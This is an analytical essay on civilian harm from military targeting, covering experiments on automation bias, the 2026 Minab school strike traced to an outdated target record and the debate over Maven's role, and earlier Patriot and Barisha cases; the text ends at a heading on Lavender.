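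Airwars gives other examples from declassified files on the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, observers mistook a child for "an unknown heavy object" that someone was dragging. Reviewers saw that the object was a smaller person when they replayed the footage on a 62-inch television. In Raqqa, Syria, in 2016, forces watched a building for six hours before a strike that killed at least seven civilians, whom they had mistaken for armed people in tactical vests. In 2017, forces struck a vehicle because of its speed, and officials who later reviewed the footage identified the two dead as children.

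These people lacked a clear picture or knowledge of ordinary life nearby, and their judgement could not make up for that. Airwars chose the cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often remote analysts are wrong. But misidentification by people was a major cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

Being close also means a soldier may be shot at, which is a strong reason to fire first. A remote analyst is safe and may be able to replay a video or ask a colleague. Some analysts watch the same street for weeks and may know its routine better than a soldier who arrived yesterday. Distance therefore matters partly because remote analysts often have a narrow view and nobody local to ask. In Kabul, fear of another bombing also took away much of the extra time a remote team usually has.

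### Whether software could hold more context than an analyst

The strongest argument for software is that a decision-support system can search far more information than a person can remember. Albergotti (2026) makes this argument about the school at Minab in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. He says that analysts missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database, and that an internet search could have revealed it.

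The same could be true of Kabul. A system might have matched one of the car's stops to the aid group's address, retrieved reports of water shortages and calculated how common white Corollas were. With video from earlier days, it might have recognised the drive as a commute. It could also have shown the same information to the strike cell and the drone operators, who instead had to exchange it by chat. An analyst following more than 60 pieces of intelligence could not easily do all of this.

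Part of the problem is the data, because software cannot retrieve a routine that nobody recorded or a building's use that nobody entered. Albergotti himself reports that military AI is mostly designed to help identify unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed sites already on a target list. Even when the system retrieves an aid group's address, it has to treat that address as a reason to doubt the bomb explanation, much as a classifier has to give a playground enough weight to affect its result.

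More data can also produce more false confirmation. Suppose a system compares an innocent driver's day with 60 unrelated threat reports, and each has a 5% chance of matching something the driver does. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Something like this may have happened in Kabul, where the team received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies at about the time the men unloaded bags and jugs at the aid group's office. A system that searched only for matches would have reinforced the mistake. To help, it would also have had to look for facts that fit an ordinary working day better than an attack.

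*Algorithms of war*, by ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds (2023), questions the promised benefits of AI decision support for both civilian protection and speed. If a military uses the time software saves to strike sooner, analysts may have no more time to check the context than before.

Larry Lewis, a defence researcher whose work Brookings describes, recommends using machines to gain time instead. An uncrewed vehicle can wait or move closer to a suspected threat because nobody on board will die if the threat is real. That could give an autonomous weapon or a remote operator some of the advantages of a soldier nearby. This approach would have helped less in Kabul, where the team feared for people at the airport.

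## Experiments on people checking a machine's identification

In Kabul, people misread what they saw, with no known involvement of software. When a decision-support system makes the mistake, a person still has to approve the target and may notice the error. Researchers have started to test how well people notice such errors, in experiments with members of the public, officer cadets and military personnel. All of these experiments concern software that gives advice.

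### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on the hypothetical school because the software labelled it a command post. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning, such as not looking for children in the yard because no alert has appeared.

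Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is probably more reliable. This can also kill civilians. The crew of the *Vincennes* had the airliner's correct altitude on their displays but acted on a wrong report. A reviewer who distrusts all software will also ignore it when it correctly labels a building as a school.

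### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practiced for five rounds with feedback, then had to identify another ten aircraft under time pressure.

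After most answers, participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

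Switching is not necessarily a mistake, though, since some people changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also found the task very hard, getting an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone doing little better than guessing has good reason to follow an adviser who is supposed to be well trained.

### The West Point experiment

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In the five easier rounds, they could work out the right answer from the picture and a guide. In the five harder rounds, one of the three identifying features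 was completely hidden.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed it after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed it when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
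| Kept their answer when AI advice was right, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often on the AI's advice than on the human analyst's. Much of the apparent trust in machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it could not help the cadets choose correctly in this experiment, because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser right or wrong at random. In a war, a claim of thorough testing could be just as unhelpful if the tests were done elsewhere, as with Maven and its desert data.

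The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, across all rounds with advice (2,072 for the cadets and 6,254 for the public). The lower rates are supposed to describe the same behaviour but are about half as high, and the paper does not explain the difference. They may be based on only some of the switches, or on more rounds. The cadets switched much less than the public in both sets of rates.

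The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice (516 and 1,592 rounds), including those where the advice was right. A better measure of how often reviewers adopt the machine's error counts only the rounds where the advice was wrong. For those rounds, the paper's statistical model estimates that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 rounds out of 516. If the advice was right in about half of the 516, cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of roughly 258 rounds, or 89%. It is implausible that people who got 77% right in practice were wrong and refused a correction that often. The count probably includes many rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

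If so, the near-identical figures for the two groups don't show that they were equally averse to AI, because the cadets were better at the task and more of their unchanged answers would have been correct. The paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is doubtful for the same reason. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

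They suggest that military education made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. All were at an American academy, 72% were men (43% in the public sample), and more had studied science or engineering. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become more common. The gap remained after the model adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The model could not adjust for the survey year, because no year included both groups.

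### A person with a camera

An Australian experiment came closer to the problem of telling civilians from combatants. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, clicking on a person to shoot them. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

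In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera and wearing military or civilian clothes. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces. Some of the labels were wrong, and the trainees knew this could happen.

The labels made no significant difference to the trainees' decisions, whether the labels were right, wrong or absent. The object the person was holding mattered much more. Dobos and colleagues report that trainees were less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera and the right decision was to hold fire. They give model coefficients instead of error rates, but if the model uses the usual logistic function, the coefficients imply about 93% correct decisions with the rifle and 29% with the camera in the clearer footage, so the trainees would have shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten.

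The trainees did much better in another series, in which a man or woman walked past holding a gun or a phone. The same calculation gives about 94% correct decisions with the phone in clear footage, so the result for the camera may depend on how the actors moved or how the scene looked. With only 81 trainees, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the labels. But it shows that people can resist automation bias and still fail as a safeguard. Because the trainees ignored the software, its wrong labels did not mislead them, but a correct label did not stop them from shooting.

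### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest study with military participants is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's advice, especially when a strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage.

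Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

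The result counts against the common claim that military reviewers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It matters more than the West Point result because the participants were judging strikes, and civilian harm was one of the considerations. But comparing approval rates measures trust in the source, and does not by itself show whether people can spot the wrong targets. A reviewer might approve fewer of the software's proposals than of an officer's and still approve the software's proposal to strike a school.

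### What the experiments leave out

Every aircraft in the task belonged to one military or the other, so participants could mistake a friend for an enemy but could not mistake an airliner for a fighter. The three features in the guide were also enough to determine the correct answer. No such list exists for deciding whether people are using a walled building as a school or a command post.

No lives depended on the participants' answers, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for taking part. Real stakes could make people more careful, but could also make them more afraid of missing an attack, as the team in Kabul was.

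Ten identifications take a few minutes, and the cadets finished the whole survey in a median of 12 minutes, but reviewing targets can be a daily job. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. One person reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. Armed forces use such systems partly for speed, as the United States reportedly did with Maven in Iran. How long reviewers spent on each target in Gaza is disputed.

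People may also become less careful after a long run of correct advice. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. But in the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

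Participants also identified the aircraft before they saw the advice, so they already had an answer to defend. An analyst who opens a file marked "probable command post" sees the software's answer before forming their own. The experiments may therefore understate how often people adopt a machine's error in practice. Analysts might adopt fewer errors if they recorded their own judgement before seeing the label, though this would take more time.

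### When the reviewer sees the same picture

Even a reviewer with no automation bias may not be an independent check. The chance that an error passes both the software and the reviewer is:

chance both are wrong = chance the software is wrong × chance the reviewer is wrong when the software is wrong

The last term equals the reviewer's ordinary error rate if the two checks are independent, but it can be much higher if both rely on the same image, because people often misidentify the same cases the software does.

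In the invented town, the software flagged 90 military buildings and 495 civilian ones, and a second check with separate evidence cut these to 81 and about 25. If the second check were instead a reviewer who had only the software's image, the reviewer might still accept 90% of the military buildings, but might also accept 60% of the civilian ones because they have the walls and masts that led the software to flag them. The list would then contain 81 military buildings and 297 civilian ones, so only about 21% of the approved targets would be military, compared with 15% before the review.

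A reviewer can make this mistake without trusting the software, because someone who saw only the image, without the software's label, could make it too. An experiment that finds no automation bias therefore can't show that human review works.

The West Point analysis of wrong advice used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The case of the school is more like the harder rounds, in which the feature that determines the answer is hidden.

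According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, software that presents a single "best" target has already filtered out the other possibilities, so the commander can only approve or reject what is left. The commentary proposes requiring systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or uncertainty, even if this slows them down. The label sets from conformal prediction would be one way to do this, but only if the model has a class for schools.

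To check a flag independently, a reviewer needs evidence that did not produce the flag and has to know where that evidence came from. If a database lists a building as a command post only because the same software flagged it a month earlier, the entry will agree with the new flag but is not independent evidence for it.

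## The strike on the school at Minab

A wrong database entry seems to have misled the people who relied on it before the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry say that US records still listed the site as military and that reviewers trusted the entry. The United States planned its opening attacks on Iran with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, and US commanders say that people made the final decisions. None of the accounts of the strike describes an autonomous weapon choosing the school.

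### The strike and the death toll

The strike came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. At least two strikes hit the school directly while it was in session, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview with the journalist Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News. Scahill describes a preschool teacher who told her five- and six-year-old pupils to get under their desks when the first explosion shattered the windows. After the next explosion, she led them outside and saw the school in flames. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a Hindustan Times summary of a Bloomberg investigation from September, says the weapons were two Tomahawk cruise missiles.

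The most detailed death toll comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who in early April counted 156 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. Drop Site gives the same totals, so its figures may not be a separate count. Bloomberg reports that 123 children were killed.

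Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives a higher figure of 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls. This figure seems to come from early Iranian statements and is hard to reconcile with a later official list that includes only 47 girls. The later counts of children differ by only three.

### An inquiry known mostly through leaks

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, without giving evidence. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. In June, Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. As of mid-October 2026, his administration had not admitted carrying out the attack, according to DeCamp.

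The Pentagon began a fuller investigation in March and has interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites officials who say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, have told some staff they intend to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on.

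Congress may force the report's release. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. But the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished.

### What had changed at the site

The school's land was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cites New York Times reporting that satellite images show a fence was built to separate the school from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's investigation, says later images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Evan Hill, a Washington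 Post reporter who works with public images, noted that colourful murals at the school had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

Some accounts, including Albergotti's, still describe the school as inside the compound, though Albergotti also mentions the new walls and separate entrance. This confusion may be a clue to the error. If the US record used the compound's old outline, every building within it would have kept the military label until someone redrew the outline. This is a guess, because the record is not public.

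A UN fact-finding mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The site had once been part of a base, but under the rule of distinction, that did not make it a military objective in 2026.

### How the old label survived

The table gives the reported sequence. The US government has published none of it as a finding.

| Step | What reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
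| Label | US records listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials |
| Change | A fence, entrances, a playground and murals appeared | Satellite images |
| Warning | In 2019 an analyst noted changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
| Handover | The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the label to Central Command | Press reports on the preliminary inquiry |
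| Processing | Maven combined the label with other data and helped rank the target | Mostly inferred from Maven's role in the war |
| Review | Reviewers remained highly confident that the site was military | Unnamed officials |
| Attack | US missiles hit the school | UN mission's official finding, and unnamed US officials |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst's note never reached the commanders who used the official target database because the analyst recorded the changes in a separate tool. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

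The military already knew it had a problem with outdated records. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of its target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in MIDB. Its intended replacement is years behind schedule.

Several people reviewed the building over the years without correcting the database. Their reviews may have made matters worse, because a record that was checked recently gives the next reader more reason to trust it, even if the check consisted of reading the same entry.

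Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least two years, and the murals were already visible on Google Earth. So the pictures probably showed signs of the change, unless they were much less clear than the public ones. An analyst working in 2019 did notice changes. Someone looking at a 2019 image labeled "Revolutionary Guard facility" might not have checked for a playground.

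The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the label to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, but investigators told the Times early on that they did "not yet fully understand" how the bad information got through. They were also looking at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. A Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson did not directly address the flaws in the database, but said in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

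US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unknown whether it requested vetting for this target.

### What Maven did in the Iran war

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's part in the war at a conference held by its maker, Palantir, on 12 March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said the system gathered information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, and combined it into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target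 and proposed how to attack it and with which munitions.

CSIS says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before it existed. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested about that many targets on the first day. These claims differ because a system can help strike a target without suggesting it, for example by matching an aircraft to a target that people chose years earlier.

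The compound at Minab was probably a long-standing target. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, say it would have been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that military lawyers would have examined the target. They were describing normal practice and did not claim to have seen this target's file. If they are right, Maven did not need to discover the site.

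Claude's role in the strike is especially doubtful. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target, contrary to widespread early reports.

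### The dispute over AI's part

Albergotti reported in March that people were to blame, and concluded that the early suspicion of AI was wrong. His sources said that the people who build target lists had missed small changes in satellite images, and that AI would probably not have made that mistake.

Six months later, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators saw overreliance on AI as one of the causes, along with faulty intelligence and outdated images. According to Hindustan Times, officials said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Albergotti's conclusion now looks premature. His account and Bloomberg's both trace the error to records that people kept, but they differ on whether the software made people less likely to find it.

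Officials are describing an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments could not measure. Whether it was reasonable to trust Maven's silence depends on what Maven could detect. Suppose a system flags 80% of stale entries and, by mistake, 10% of sound ones. A sound entry then passes without a flag 90% of the time and a stale one 20% of the time:

likelihood ratio for "no flag" = 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

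An analyst who gets no flag can multiply the odds that the entry is sound by 4.5. But if the system has no function for detecting stale entries, it never flags any, so the multiplier is 1 and the absence of a flag is not evidence that the entry is sound. An analyst who hasn't been told which system is in use can't tell the two apart when no flag appears.

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software caused the botched attack. The company has an obvious interest in denying fault, but its statement is compatible with Bloomberg's account. If Maven was never meant to find deficient intelligence, the staff who expected it to do so had misunderstood their tool, which leaves open who told them, or let them believe, that it would.

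A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag errors that people may have missed. This suggests that Maven lacked such a function in February, or had a weaker one, but does not establish that Palantir had promised one.

The evidence for overreliance is also secondhand. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous officials, and the passages that other outlets relay do not show how many staff trusted Maven in this way or whether any of them handled the Minab target. The published investigation might confirm overreliance across the campaign but find little sign of it in this case.

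### Speed and staff cuts

Other critics put more weight on the pace of the attack. According to The New Indian Express, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. Intelligence staff, image specialists, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed targets, so people do seem to have checked the Minab target. But without new information about the school, each reviewer was checking the same old label.

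The Pentagon had also cut the teams that are supposed to raise such doubts. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. If one person had three 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, they could spend about two minutes on each. A team of ten could spend nearly 22 minutes on each, enough time to look up an address.

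In September Thomas Massie, a Republican member of the House, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. It links the strike to Hegseth's dismantling of the Pentagon's civilian-protection work and his removal of senior military lawyers. The resolution is an opponent's accusation, and the fact that the cuts came before the strike does not prove that they caused it. The analyst's note had gone astray in 2019, long before the cuts. With a full team, though, people whose job was to look for civilians might have reviewed the site.

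Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, blames a longer decline in targeting as a career. He told the Los Angeles Times that it happened over two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. On his account, rebuilding the civilian-harm team would help, but the military would still be short of people who know how to keep a target list up to date.

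### The UN mission's account

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times). The finding is not binding. The mission's report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so it would be hard to dismiss the mission as Tehran's advocate.

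The mission also says the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. The leaks from the Pentagon do not mention this intelligence. It may fit with the outdated record, which would have made the site seem military, while the report of a commander would have been a reason to hit it on the first day. But it could also mean that the leaked account leaves out a separate mistake.

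The two accounts differ more clearly on what the attackers knew. The mission says that the United States directed the strikes at the school building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which it considers worse than negligence. Bloomberg's sources say that reviewers were highly confident in the military label. Both could be right if commanders knew that their records were often old but still trusted this one. The Asser Institute's harsher analysis argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that the people responsible could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

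The legal dispute depends on the state of mind of the people who approved the target, and the unpublished investigation should contain the best evidence of it. If they believed the label, the strike was a misidentification, even if they were reckless to believe it.

### Whether the school resembled earlier targets

The reporting points to an outdated record, which can arise without any model comparing the school with earlier targets. The school had a wall and stood next to a base, two of the features that raised the threat score in the invented classifier, but these are not enough to show that software flagged it because it looked like past targets.

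Maven's weak scores for recognising objects therefore have little bearing on this case. Air Force Times mentions the strike soon after citing Maven's accuracy figures, but none of the accounts above says that image recognition labelled the school. Better recognition software would have corrected the entry only if someone had used it to re-examine the site.

The database entry's edit history and Maven's logs could change this conclusion. The edit history would show who created the label, when, and from what. If an algorithm had renewed the label after 2016 by analysing images of the walled school, a learned similarity cue might have contributed. Maven's logs could show whether the system retrieved the site from the existing list or proposed it as a new target, and whether any model scored the building. A score would change the conclusion only if investigators also found that it had affected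 the site's selection or its place in the queue.

They could then run the model again on the images from before the strike, once unaltered and once with the base hidden, as researchers have done with radar images of vehicles. If the school's score fell sharply when the base was hidden, the model had been relying on the base to score the school.

The source of the intelligence about the commander also matters, but the Reuters report does not give it. If the intelligence came from an informant or an intercepted call that people misinterpreted, it has nothing to do with classifiers. If software inferred his presence from phone contacts or movements that resembled those of known commanders, the strike would involve a wrong inference from behaviour as well as a stale record. Proof that planners used Maven for the strike would not show whether a classifier was involved, because Maven can display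 an old label without analysing it.

### Checks that could have exposed the error

Comparing images over time was the most direct check available. Albergotti's sources say that in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers normally look over each target and, if they notice an anomaly, ask for computer vision software to compare older and newer images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer with one old image and a confident label has no reason to ask. Running the comparison on every fixed target would remove the need for a reviewer to notice something wrong first.

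Such a comparison would have shown a new fence and a new entrance, but military sites get new fences too. The playground, sports markings and murals were much better evidence of a school, but the software would have had to recognise them or pass the images to someone who could.

Public sources could have shown that the building was a school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could list a fake school to protect a headquarters, so a listing alone should not remove a target. But it would be a reason to look at recent images or find out who goes through the gate in the morning.

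This kind of check takes little time, even at the speed of the Iran campaign. If 80 of 1,000 targets had a listed school, clinic or place of worship within 100 metres, and each took half an hour to examine, the work would take 40 hours, or four hours each for a team of ten. The one person left on Central Command's team would have had to work all 40 hours alone. A 100-metre search would also flag many real bases with schools next door, but planners need to know about those schools anyway.

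The military could also have found the error without a new image or a public map, because one of its own analysts had noticed the changes in 2019. It needed either a link between the analyst's tool and the target database or a rule that anyone who finds a change must correct the entry. Palantir's new review tools may help with other outdated records, but they will miss a note like the analyst's if it is stored in a system that Maven can't search.

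## Other attacks in which software helped identify the target

The error at Minab seems to have begun in a database that people maintained. In several other attacks, software reportedly played a larger role in finding or classifying the target, using methods that ranged from hand-written rules to scores learned from surveillance data. In every attack where the decision-maker was reported, a person decided to attack, so the software was a decision-support system.

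| Case | What the software did | What people did | Who was harmed | Learned similarity cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot batteries, Iraq, 2003 | Classified two allied jets as missiles | Accepted the advice to fire | Three aircrew killed | None, because engineers wrote the rules |
| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | Reportedly detected a vehicle that people had missed | A commander called in the attack | Two men killed and one maimed | Unsupported |
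| Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Iraq, 2024 | Unknown | Carried out the strike | A student killed | Unsupported |
| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | Reportedly scored people by likeness to known militants | Approved targets after checks of disputed length | Unknown number of people wrongly marked | Reported by intelligence staff, but not traced to a named victim |
| The Gospel, Gaza, from 2023 | Proposed buildings and other sites | Reviewed and approved them | Unknown | Plausible |

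### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

A US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet in Iraq in March 2003 after the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. In another incident, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Brookings cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, which found that the operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

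A Patriot's radar measures how an object moves, and the computer compares the track with threat profiles written by engineers. These profiles can fail in much the same way as those a model learns from past targets. A jet descending fast towards a battery may fit a profile meant for a missile, just as a walled school may fit a pattern meant for command posts.

The crew also did not receive the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal, a coded reply that should have identified the jet as friendly. Either the jet's transmitter was not working or the battery could not receive the signal.

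The US military had expected heavy missile attacks and relied on automation to respond quickly enough. According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie had crossed a Patriot's radar and the computer had mistaken one in 4,000 for a missile, it would have reported about ten false missiles, more than the nine real attacks. The low base rate caused the same problem in the invented town.

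The US Army later restricted the Patriot's automation. Crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the software detects and tracks objects but a person decides whether to fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, they typically still use automatic mode, which makes the Patriot an autonomous weapon. Automatic mode could therefore still apply to a jet that the computer mistakes for an anti-radiation missile, as it did the Tornado.

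Having a person supervise that mode may not help much. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the army's studies of the shootdowns, wrote in 2017 that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and intervening when it goes wrong.

### A vehicle near the Baghdadi raid

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from work at an olive press. US helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

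Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, says that Project Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. This detail comes from Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The US military has not published its own account of the software's role.

The software may have worked as intended. A detector that marks a vehicle is correct if a vehicle is there, whoever is inside. To judge whether the men were a threat, someone had to know who they were or why they were on that road. The commander probably knew little more than that a vehicle was moving near a raid, which would also be true of any local resident driving home.

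A similarity cue would have played a part only if the software had labelled the vehicle as hostile because it shared features with earlier targets. Maven could be used to recognise enemy vehicles, but Shabibi reports only that the software detected this one. The software may still have contributed to the deaths, since a commander can't attack a vehicle that nobody has noticed. Better detection gives a military more objects to judge, which can endanger civilians if its judgement doesn't also improve.

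The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

### A strike with no record of the software's role

It is unclear whether software was used in the strike that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq in February 2024. The US military says it has "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that its technology chief had linked to Maven.

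Airwars reports that up to three civilians were said to have died in that night's strikes, and that the Pentagon accepted one death in a review it released in 2025. A condolence letter to al-Rawi's family, dated 29 January 2025, did not explain how he died. His brother says the family received no compensation from the US military.

The strikes also reportedly killed up to five medical workers of the Popular Mobilisation Forces, Iranian-backed groups that Iraq has partly integrated into its armed forces, and damaged a field hospital. The law of war protects medical workers and hospitals even when they belong to an armed force. If the attackers mistook the hospital for a military site, the case would resemble the hypothetical school more closely than al-Rawi's death does. But the reports don't establish that anyone aimed at the hospital, or that software proposed it as a target.

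The US military may find it easier to answer such questions about later strikes. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure would help investigators if it stays attached when the information enters a target file.

### How Lavender was said to score people

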